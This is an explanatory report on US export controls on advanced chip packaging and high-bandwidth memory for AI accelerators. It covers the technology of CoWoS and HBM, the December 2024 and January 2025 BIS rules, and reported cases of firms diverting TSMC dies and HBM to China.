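# Export controls on advanced chip packaging for AI accelerators

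## What is advanced packaging, and why do AI accelerators depend on it?

Export controls on advanced packaging restrict the tools, parts and services used to assemble AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. The United States introduced its first China-wide controls on packaging equipment in December 2024. Until then, its chip controls on China had concentrated on finished processors and on the machines that build circuits on silicon, a stage completed before packaging begins.

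A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a processed wafer. For decades packaging was a cheap last step, in which a contractor wrapped one die in protective plastic and gave it metal contacts for a circuit board. Advanced packaging joins several dies in one package, with connections far denser than a circuit board allows. Parekh's *AI: Yet another AI Chip Bottleneck in Asia* quotes New York Times reporting from June 2026 that a simple package costs close to $40 and an advanced one perhaps $500.

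The best-known process is CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate), which belongs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, or maker of dies designed by other firms. TSMC has sold CoWoS since the early 2010s, but demand was fairly modest until ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, according to Domino Theory, a Taiwan-focused news site.

### From wafer to finished accelerator

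A foundry builds transistors and wiring on a silicon wafer 300 mm across, in a grid of identical dies. Fine probes test each die before a saw cuts the wafer apart. Early testing matters because one bad part can ruin an expensive package. If a package holds two processor dies and eight memory stacks, and each part has a 99% chance of working, all ten will work only about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power), even if assembly adds no faults.

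AI accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of thin memory dies stacked vertically. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Each stack in Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, has 12 dies.

In the "chip on wafer" part of CoWoS, the packager places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring that connects them. The interposer is still part of a larger wafer at this point. The packager solders the dies and stacks to it, fills the gaps beneath them with resin and moulds a protective compound around them. It then thins the underside of the wafer until the vertical wiring is exposed, adds larger solder bumps there and cuts the wafer into units.

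In the "on substrate" step, the packager mounts each unit on a substrate, a small rigid board of plastic, glass fibre and copper that spreads the tiny contacts out to the spacing of an ordinary circuit board. The packager then fits a stiffener or lid to carry away heat and tests the whole assembly again.

### Vias, bumps and bonds

Advanced packages mainly use three kinds of connection. A through-silicon via is a vertical hole through a piece of silicon, filled with copper to carry signals or power from one face to the other. Vias link the layers of an HBM stack and carry current through a silicon interposer to the substrate below. Microbumps are tiny beads of solder that connect a die to whatever lies beneath it. In hybrid bonding, machines press two very flat surfaces together so that their copper pads fuse directly, without solder.

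Pitch, the distance from the centre of one contact to the centre of the next, is the key measure for all of these. On a square grid, halving the pitch quadruples the number of contacts in a given area. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes a recent Intel test package with bumps at pitches of 110, 55 and 36 micrometres. A square millimetre holds about 83 contacts at 110 micrometres and about 770 at 36. Hybrid bonding at 9 micrometres would fit more than 12,000.

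CoWoS is a 2.5D process, since the dies sit side by side on a shared base. TSMC sells it in several variants:

- CoWoS-S has an interposer made from a single piece of silicon, which allows very fine wiring but becomes fragile and costly at large sizes.
- CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper, which are cheaper but coarser.
- CoWoS-L also has a mostly polymer base, with small silicon bridges embedded where two dies need dense links.

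TSMC's expansion now centres on CoWoS-L, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm.

In 3D packaging the dies sit on top of one another, so signals travel a shorter distance through more contacts. TSMC's version is SoIC, which relies on hybrid bonding. A manufacturer can combine the two approaches by stacking a few small dies with SoIC and then placing the resulting block in a CoWoS package, according to the technology site Penchan. Heat is the main drawback of stacking processors, because the lower die's heat has to escape through the one above.

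### Why one die is not enough

Lithography machines project a circuit pattern onto the wafer one field at a time. On current machines the field measures 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres, and a conventional die cannot be larger than that. Engineers call this the reticle limit, after the reticle, the plate that holds the pattern. To use more silicon than that, a designer has to join several dies, and the connections between them must be fast enough for software to treat them as one processor.

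AI accelerators also depend on advanced packaging for memory bandwidth. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters at one byte each and serves a single user, an accelerator that reads 3.35 terabytes a second needs about 21 milliseconds to read them all. That caps output at roughly 48 tokens a second, however fast the accelerator does arithmetic. Serving many users at once lets each read produce tokens for all of them, but bandwidth still often limits speed. Each HBM stack in the accelerators compared below has 1,024 data lines, and an interposer has room for thousands of such lines beside one processor, while a circuit board does not. AI accelerators therefore get their bandwidth by sharing a package with HBM, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly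 weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* notes.

Two Nvidia products show both effects. The H100 of 2022 has one processor die, and the B200 of 2024 has two.

| | H100 (SXM version) | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor dies | 1 | 2 |
| Total processor die area | 814 mm² | about 1,600 mm² |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion |
| Active HBM stacks | 5 | 8 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L |

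The B200's area is an estimate, since Nvidia says only that both dies are as large as the reticle allows. The B200 has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, because it has two dies instead of one and each holds 1.3 times as many. Its memory bandwidth is 2.4 times the H100's, because each HBM stack is about 50% faster and there are eight stacks instead of five. The second die helped make room for the extra stacks, since HBM has to sit along the processor's edge and two dies have more edge than one. The two dies exchange data at 10 terabytes a second, faster than the package reads its memory.

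Packages are still growing. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in October 2026 that the company was mass-producing packages at five times the reticle size and developing versions at nine and fourteen times, according to Zhang Yaqi (张雅琦) in *台积电法说会*. At five times, one interposer covers about 4,300 square millimetres, so a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 16 by area, and fewer in practice because the round edge wastes space. TSMC therefore plans to move to large rectangular panels. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reports that the company aims to start pilot production in mid-2027.

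### Who can package an accelerator

The industry measures CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers per month. TrendForce's June 2026 article relays an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 for TSMC during 2026, higher than the 75,000 to 80,000 in an earlier TrendForce report. In September, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gave 130,000 for the end of the year and a planned 260,000 by 2028. These figures come mostly from investors and suppliers, but they agree fairly well.

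Estimates of TSMC's share of all advanced packaging differ. Handel Jones, an analyst whom Parekh quotes from the New York Times, puts it at about 95%. But the estimate in TrendForce's June article adds 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month from outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test chips for others. That would give TSMC's own lines between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total. Part of the gap may come from how overflow work is counted, since some OSATs do this work for TSMC under its direction. The largest OSATs are ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China.

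Almost none of this capacity is spare. In June 2026, Jones put CoWoS output about 30% short of demand, while the investors cited in TrendForce's article put the gap at 20% and expected it to narrow to 10% by the end of the year. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, still found CoWoS in short supply in September, and in October Tom's Hardware covered reports, which TSMC had not confirmed, of a price rise of up to 20%. Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, according to figures from the trade paper DIGITIMES cited by Zuhair in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. That is about two-thirds of TSMC's output for the year if its capacity rises steadily from 80,000 to 130,000 wafers a month.

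Location also limits supply. TSMC makes advanced dies in Arizona but has to fly them to Taiwan for CoWoS, according to 愛傳媒's *AI命脈掌握在台灣* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the New York Times article. TSMC aims to have CoWoS and 3D packaging in Arizona by 2029, and Amkor may start advanced packaging there sooner. In June 2026, Amkor announced a ten-year agreement to provide TSMC with advanced packaging and testing in Arizona (Amkor, 2026). It plans to start production at its new plant there in 2028, according to SemiWiki's *TSMC breaks cover with a 10-year Amkor packaging deal*. Amkor has since raised its planned investment in the site to about $12 billion, according to Evertiq's *Amkor expands Arizona campus to $12 billion investment* (2026).

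Intel is the main alternative outside Taiwan. Its EMIB process embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of using a full interposer. SemiAnalysis considers the newest version, EMIB-T, the most credible rival to CoWoS for large accelerators and expects Google to use it in an upcoming chip. Samsung also offers 2.5D packaging in South Korea. So a designer can already package an accelerator outside Taiwan, but not yet at volumes close to TSMC's.

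### Tools and materials

The equipment comes from a wider group of companies than the packaging does, and from more countries.

| Step | Main toolmakers |
|---|---|
| Etching vias and filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research (United States); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Thinning and cutting wafers | Disco (Japan) |
| Soldering dies to interposers or into HBM stacks | ASMPT, Kulicke & Soffa (Singapore); Hanmi (South Korea) |
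| Hybrid bonding | BESI (Netherlands); EV Group (Austria) |
| Wet cleaning and etching | GPTC, Scientech (Taiwan) |
| Inspection | KLA, Onto Innovation (United States); Camtek (Israel) |
| Final testing | Advantest (Japan); Teradyne (United States) |

Buyers wait at least seven to nine months for these machines, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, July 2026).

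The supply of ABF, an insulating film used in substrates for high-end processors, is even more concentrated than the supply of the tools. The Japanese company Ajinomoto holds more than 95% of the ABF market, according to James (2026), in *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*.

### Chokepoints and the basics of US export control

Export-control analysts look for chokepoints, which are production steps controlled by so few suppliers that denying access to them stops or slows the product. A country cut off from the step must also be unable to build its own version or design around it soon. And the suppliers must either operate in the states that want the control or depend on technology from them. The standard example is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines, and they contain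 American components.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is in charge of US export controls on chip packaging. Its Commerce Control List describes goods, software and technology by their technical properties, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item and its destination. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points out that the Entity List covers only the firms and subsidiaries BIS has named, and that some Chinese companies have restructured to avoid it.

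The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expanded it to cover chips that foreign factories made for the Chinese company Huawei. Since nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, the rule lets the US government restrict many products that never enter the United States.

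Advanced AI chips have their own entry on the control list, ECCN 3A090. Part a covers the most powerful chips, and part c, which BIS added in December 2024, covers HBM. The first version of the entry, from October 2022, depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links for the Chinese market. BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

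TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The factor of two is there because each operation includes a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved, and the exporter must use whichever length gives the highest TPP. Under the 2023 thresholds, part a covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres. The density test exists because a buyer could otherwise get the same computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips.

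The H100 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. That is more than three times the main threshold. The B200's TPP is about 36,000.

TPP is a total for everything in the package, so packaging can change a chip's legal status. For example, two separate dies of 750 square millimetres, each with a TPP of 3,000, each have a performance density of 4 and fall below both of part a's thresholds. Joined in one package, they have a TPP of 6,000, and part a applies.

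## What did the December 2024 rules restrict in packaging?

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted two kinds of etching machine, one kind of design software and high-bandwidth memory. It left ordinary bonding machines and China's largest packaging contractors mostly unrestricted, and it did not name CoWoS. The changes came in two rules that took effect on December 2. The main rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024), changed the control list. Exporters had until December 31 to comply with most of its provisions on tools and memory. Its country-wide controls apply to Macau and to the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China. A companion rule added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

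### Etching machines and design software

Both etching entries concern through-silicon vias. Entry 3B001.c.4 covers machines that etch the holes, but only if they meet three conditions together:

- They remove silicon at more than 7 micrometres a minute.
- The depth of the etch varies by no more than 2% across the wafer.
- They can make vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

A via 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep just meets the 10:1 depth-to-width condition, and a machine working at the speed threshold would etch it in about seven minutes. BIS believes that this ratio separates advanced packaging from older uses of vias. It added the speed and uniformity conditions because mass production depends on them.

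Entry 3B001.c.3 covers machines for the "reveal etch", which removes silicon from the back of a wafer until the buried vias appear. It covers only machines that have at least two independent radio-frequency power sources and two independent gas sources, compensate for uneven grinding, and detect when they have reached the vias. Silicon interposers also contain vias, so both entries can affect CoWoS production, although neither "CoWoS" nor "interposer" appears in the control-list text.

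The software entry, 3D992.b, covers programs for designing a chip from several dies. In its explanation of the rule, BIS describes software that handles complex 3D layouts and simulates signal loss and interference, but the legal text is broader. It covers programs that do floor planning and let engineers design or simulate the dies and the package together.

Most other packaging equipment stayed in two older entries, 3B991 and 3B992. BIS controls the equipment in these entries only for anti-terrorism reasons, and those controls do not by themselves require a licence for China.

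| Packaging step | Control-list entry | Licence for all of China? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching through-silicon vias | 3B001.c.4 | Yes |
| Revealing vias from the back of the wafer | 3B001.c.3 | Yes |
| Designing multi-die packages (software) | 3D992.b | Yes |
| Filling vias with copper | None specific to vias | No |
| Processing and separating very thin wafers | 3B991.b.1.k | No |
| Bonding dies | 3B991.b.3 | No |
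| Testing finished chips | 3B992.b.4 | No |

The bonder entry covers certain machines that place dies to within 10 micrometres for "hybrid integrated circuits", an old term for modules that combine several components on one base. The term is unrelated to hybrid bonding. BIS also tightened many controls on deposition machines, which add layers of material, but none of those entries mentions through-silicon vias.

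BIS was stricter with Chinese companies that build packaging tools than with those that use them. An exporter needs a licence to send any part on the control list to China for developing or producing chipmaking equipment. Until December 2024, a note limited this requirement to equipment for the front end, the stages before packaging. BIS removed the limit, partly because it feared that buyers would claim to be making packaging tools and then use the parts in front-end tools. An American company can therefore sell a finished bonder to an ordinary Chinese packager without a licence, but generally needs one to sell listed components to a Chinese bonder manufacturer.

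The rule has no general licence requirement for packaging services, but it limits what Americans may do with the restricted tools. A US citizen or company needs a licence to ship or service a via etcher in China that meets the new specifications, even if the machine falls outside US jurisdiction.

### The threshold for high-bandwidth memory

The new entry 3A090.c covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. This density is the stack's bandwidth divided by the area it occupies. If the stack has its own package, the exporter uses the package's bandwidth and area instead. BIS chose density over total bandwidth so that designers could not avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks.

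HBM3 has 1,024 data lines, each of which carries up to 6.4 gigabits a second. That gives 1,024 × 6.4 ÷ 8, or about 819 gigabytes a second. A stack measures roughly 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 7.4, well over the limit. The same calculation, with approximate areas, gives these results for three generations:

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack | Approximate area | Density (GB/s per mm²) |
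|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 256 GB/s | 92 mm² | 2.8 |
| HBM2E | 410 GB/s | 110 mm² | 3.7 |
| HBM3 | 819 GB/s | 110 mm² | 7.4 |

According to BIS, every HBM stack in production in December 2024 exceeded the threshold. The control also covers memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, because they make it with American equipment. Chinese companies cannot avoid the control by buying through subsidiaries abroad, because the licence requirement applies to those subsidiaries too. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law-firm summary, BIS presumes approval of a licence application if neither the recipient nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, and otherwise presumes denial.

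Once a packager joins HBM to a processor, 3A090.c no longer applies, provided that the combined chip's main function is processing. The exporter then looks only at the chip's total processing performance and performance density. Nvidia's H20, a processor designed to comply with the 2023 rules on sales to China, could therefore keep its HBM3. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed this out in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Memory attached only to a control die, which manages the stack's connections, still counts as HBM.

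BIS also changed its test for whether a memory factory counts as advanced and therefore faces strict limits on what suppliers can send it. The old test depended on the size of the features on each die, so a factory could stack older dies without counting as advanced. The new test covers memory with very small cells, as well as any memory that holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of footprint. For example, an 8-gigabit die of 92 square millimetres holds about 0.09 gigabits per square millimetre, but a stack of eight holds about 0.70. In January 2025 BIS amended the definition again to add memory with more than 3,000 vias per die.

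### License Exception HBM

Some older memory can still go to China without an individual licence. The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a list of US partners that includes Japan and South Korea, and must not have a parent company in a D:5 country. The memory's density must be below 3.3, which allows most HBM2 but nothing newer. The designer of the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must send it straight to the packaging site. The packaging cannot happen at a Chinese facility that produces advanced chips.

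The remaining conditions depend on who owns the packaging site. A packager headquartered in the United States or a partner country must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the product to the named designer, even if the site is in China. Any other packager, including a Chinese one, must return the finished chips to the exporter, who counts the HBM units inside them. A discrepancy above 1% blocks further shipments to that designer or packager until the exporter resolves it. For example, if an exporter sends out 10,000 units and the returned chips contain 9,880, the discrepancy is 1.2% and shipments stop. An exporter that cannot resolve the discrepancy must report it to BIS within 60 days. BIS expected about ten such reports a year.

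The finished chip must also stay below the thresholds for AI processors. BIS exempted work under a separate temporary licence, which lets companies from outside the D:5 countries assemble and test chips in China for customers elsewhere. In the December 2024 rule, BIS set the HBM part of that licence to expire on December 31, 2026.

### Named companies and foreign-made tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) lists 140 organisations, most of which make chipmaking equipment, supply materials or write design software. It does not include China's three largest packaging contractors, JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and Huatian. Some of the listed companies matter to packaging indirectly, such as Piotech, which makes wafer-bonding machines as well as deposition tools. The most relevant chipmaker is Wuhan Xinxin (XMC), which Allen describes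 as Huawei's main partner for making HBM.

BIS attached a "Footnote 5" to nine of the new entries, including XMC, and to seven existing ones. The footnote extends the restrictions on those organisations to many foreign-made tools. It is one of two new foreign direct product rules:

- The equipment rule applies to all of China, but only to a short list of advanced tools. The via etchers are on it and bonders are not.
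- The Footnote 5 rule applies only to the named organisations, but to a much longer list of tools, which includes bonders and testers.

Both rules can put a foreign machine under US jurisdiction if it contains even one chip made with American equipment. BIS counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of making the chip, so using American tools at any of these stages can be enough. Because American tools are common in chip factories, BIS tells exporters to treat any chip in a machine as a warning sign and to investigate before they ship.

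BIS exempted 33 countries from the equipment rule, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom. The exemption covers tools shipped from these countries, unless the company shipping them has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list, but a country can gain the exemption by adopting equivalent controls. Tokyo Electron can therefore ship a via etcher from Japan to China without a US licence under this rule, though it must still follow Japanese law. An American toolmaker needs a US licence to ship the same kind of machine to China from a factory in Malaysia.

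For bonders, the seller's location matters only if the buyer has a Footnote 5 entry. A Singaporean company shipping a bonder from Singapore to SwaySure, a memory maker on the list, would need a US licence. Under the same provisions, a South Korean company shipping one from South Korea would not, because South Korea belongs to Country Group A:5.

### Allen's assessment

Allen considers the country-wide control on HBM the main advance. Earlier rules restricted AI processors but let Chinese companies buy huge quantities of the memory those processors need. Allen cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip, and argues that a successful cut-off would devastate China's AI ambitions. The controls on via-etching tools support the cut-off by making it harder for China to produce its own HBM.

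The HBM control begins at a density of 2, and the licence exception has a ceiling of 3.3. Allen's analysis mistakenly gives 3.3 as the point where the control begins, but its practical conclusion is still about right: HBM2 can go to China under strict conditions, while newer generations cannot.

Allen stresses delay more than any other weakness in the controls. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that HBM controls were likely, and Chinese companies were stockpiling by early August. Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly acquired 7 million Samsung HBM chips in the month before the controls took effect, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. The industry site Design & Reuse cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 11.4 million stacks from Samsung before the controls tightened.

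Allen also criticises BIS's treatment of two Chinese memory makers, including its decision to leave CXMT off the Entity List even though the company was preparing to make HBM2. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* puts HBM2 more than two generations behind the market leaders. An unconfirmed DigiTimes report said Japan, whose toolmakers sell to CXMT, had argued against listing it. Allen thinks the tools CXMT buys for ordinary memory will give it experience it can later apply to HBM, especially as Chinese toolmakers are advancing faster in etching and deposition than in lithography.

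XMC is on the list, but BIS made it eligible for a new exception, Restricted Fabrication Facility. The exception lets suppliers sell XMC less advanced tools, potentially including bonders, if they notify BIS 45 days ahead and confirm each year that XMC is not using the equipment for advanced chips. Allen doubts that these checks would stop XMC from buying tools for older products and later switching them to HBM. His concern is reasonable because the checks would mostly detect a switch after XMC had the machines.

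### The alleged recovery of HBM in China

Some banned memory reportedly continued to reach China inside finished packages. The SemiWiki forum post *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?* reproduces an account, apparently from SemiAnalysis. The account alleges that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's only HBM distributor in Greater China, shipped HBM2E to Faraday, a Taiwanese chip-design services company. Faraday then had the packager SPIL combine the memory with a cheap 16-nanometre logic die. The packages went to China, where buyers allegedly recovered the HBM to use in AI processors.

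HBM2E sold separately to a Chinese buyer would have faced a presumption of denial, and its bandwidth density of about 3.7 was too high for the licence exception. When packaged with a processor, it fell outside the HBM control, and the processor was too weak to trigger the limits on AI chips. BIS had set no limit on how much HBM could be packaged with a weak processor.

The amount of memory recovered is unclear. The post puts Huawei's stockpile at 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C processors, but Huawei built up that supply before the ban.

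SemiAnalysis published a follow-up article in September 2025. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), a critical digest of that article, SemiAnalysis treated the Faraday and CoAsia route as closed because revenue figures had returned to normal. The digest objects that this is a single piece of evidence, and notes that SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in dramatic findings because it sells supply-chain research to investors. SemiAnalysis cautioned that HBM smuggling might not have stopped entirely.

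## How do the foundry rules use packaging to check who a chip is for?

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of the foreign direct product rule. The die matched one TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

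Allen, the CSIS analyst, estimated that Huawei obtained more than 2 million dies this way, and Lennart Heim of RAND, another think tank, estimated nearly 3 million. In a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar writes of "millions" of dies in 2023 and 2024 and calls Sophgo a Huawei front company. TSMC exported the dies unpackaged. Huawei's later Ascend 910C joins two such dies in one package, so 2 million would be enough for a million processors if none failed during assembly.

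TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and told the Commerce Department about the match. In November 2024 the department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, in a rule that added 16 organisations in China and Singapore. TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more, according to an April 2025 Reuters report cited in a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

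### Why BIS turned to packagers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already issued guidance that foundries should treat an order as a warning sign and investigate if the product would contain both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. In January 2025 BIS concluded that this was not enough and issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which the industry calls the foundry due diligence rule.

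One problem was that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the performance thresholds in 3A090. Another was that a foundry that does not control the final packaging cannot know what finished chip its dies will be part of. BIS gives the example of a customer who orders a die with just under 50 billion transistors and then hires an OSAT to build it into a package that exceeds the thresholds.

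Foundries that do their own packaging can also be misled. Their contracts may forbid them from analysing a customer's design files, and even with the files it can be hard to tell how fast a chip will be. BIS therefore based the new rule on two things that manufacturers can check for themselves. A foundry knows which process it used to make a die, and it can ask the packager how many transistors the finished package has.

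### The presumption and the ways to overcome it

The rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31. It applies to logic chips that are made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or that have non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. That includes most recent phone and laptop processors as well as AI chips. When a foundry or OSAT wants to export such a chip, or move it within a foreign country, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Without the data-centre presumption, 3A090.a would leave out weaker chips designed for other uses.

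The presumption binds only foundries and OSATs. They can overcome it in three ways:

- The designer is "approved" or "authorized" and provides a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's performance is below the limits in 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the package is below a transistor limit.
- An approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

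Without one of these, a customer's word about the chip's performance does not count, and the foundry must follow every licence requirement for 3A090.a.

BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet, Taiwan's MediaTek, and several defence contractors. An authorized designer does not need to be on that list, but it must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of US allies and partners. It must not be located in Macau or a D:5 country, or have an ultimate parent headquartered there. It must also agree to give the foundry information for BIS.

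The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant authorized status to be temporary. The original rule required designers to apply for approval by April 13, 2026, to keep the status, and let them keep it for only 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, 2026, to give designers more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications.

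The list of approved OSATs has 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor, Powertech and Intel, as well as TSMC and Samsung, which also run foundries. BIS considered only companies headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries, so the list excludes JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. Companies that apply to join either list must agree to let US officials inspect their sites, and BIS can suspend or remove them later.

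A genuine AI chip remains controlled even if its designer is approved or authorized. Nvidia's H100, for example, would still fall under 3A090.a, as its datasheet would confirm. A separate BIS licence exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets a foundry send such controlled dies to private companies outside Macau and the D:5 countries for development, production or storage. The recipient must not have a parent company in those places, and the January 2025 rule requires the chip's designer to be approved or authorized.

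### Counting transistors

The two packaging routes depend on the "aggregated approximated transistor count". The manufacturer multiplies the area of each advanced logic die in the package by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre, then adds up the results. This usually overstates the true number, because designers rarely fill a die completely. If the result is too high, the manufacturer can instead estimate the number from the layout file with standard design software.

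Law-firm summaries of the limits differ. The regulation itself sets them as follows:

| Year of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | No higher limit given |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

A package with HBM can therefore still qualify if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, but it can't use the higher limits. The gap in 2028 looks like a drafting mistake because, read literally, the rule would lower the limit for packages without HBM back to 30 billion for that year. The Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted the same wording in a February 2025 correction.

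Suppose a designer that is neither approved nor authorized orders a die of 180 square millimetres. The process fits about 100 million transistors in a square millimetre, which is typical of 7-nanometre chips, so the die's approximated transistor count is 180 × 100 million, or 18 billion. A package with one of these dies is below the 30 billion threshold, so if TSMC or an approved OSAT does the packaging, its attestation overcomes the presumption, even if the package also contains HBM.

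A package with two of these dies has a transistor count of 36 billion. That exceeds the limit in 2026 and in 2027, when the limit without HBM is 35 billion. From 2029 the package would pass, but only without HBM. The dies are identical in every case, so inspecting them at the foundry would not reveal which package they were for.

BIS considers a chip below these limits very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip. The H100 has twice as many transistors as the highest limit. A single die made on the process in the example would reach 30 billion transistors at 300 square millimetres, well under half the maximum die size.

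### Reports to BIS and industry objections

Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the chips they make for authorized designers that are, or are presumed to be, 3A090.a chips. BIS does not require these reports for approved designers. Each report gives the designer's name and address, the products and the number sold. The foundry also submits a vetting form about the customer, with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If the foundry cannot explain a "yes", it must investigate further before going ahead. BIS put the duty on foundries because only a few can make these chips, while there are far more designers and packagers.

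In March 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly all of the US chip industry by revenue, asked BIS to narrow the rule. It wanted BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI, and chips that foundries make to test their own processes. It also wanted an exemption for "multi-project wafers", on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. These wafers typically yield a few hundred dies of each design. As a fallback, the association suggested a cap of 600 dies or 10 wafers per customer per run.

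Its most serious objection was that the rule required the attestation too early. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it can ship the wafers to that OSAT. The OSAT has not built the package by then, so it can describe only the planned design. The association wanted BIS to drop the advance attestation when the wafers go to an approved OSAT. BIS would then have relied more heavily on the OSAT to refuse a package that turned out to be too powerful.

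On narrower points, the association asked BIS to leave "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but help keep the wafer surface even during manufacturing, out of the transistor count. It noted that companies that only test chips can join the OSAT list, although in practice only the packager can confirm the count. It also asked whether an OSAT's approval extends to its subsidiaries. The answer matters for ASE, which owns SPIL, the packager in the alleged HBM recovery scheme.

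### The dispute over whether the rule was in force

The foundry rule determines when companies must treat a chip as a 3A090.a item, but other parts of the regulations set the licence requirement. In January 2025 BIS also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended that requirement to the whole world. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The announcement left it unclear whether a foundry still needed a licence to send presumed AI chips to an unapproved customer in a country such as Singapore or Malaysia.

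There was a good textual case that chips covered by the presumption still needed a licence worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had stated in its February 2025 correction that this requirement applied from January 31, 2025. BIS had not removed it from the regulations, and in April 2026 was still amending the foundry rule to extend the deadline for designers. But a foundry could argue that the requirement came from a rule that BIS had promised not to enforce.

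On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad need a licence. Nellis (2026) reported in *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers* that the guidance did not address front companies that order their own designs from a foundry. On June 8, Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Andy Kim (Democrat) asked BIS to close that gap, which they said would "substantially undermine" every other restriction on China's access to computing power.

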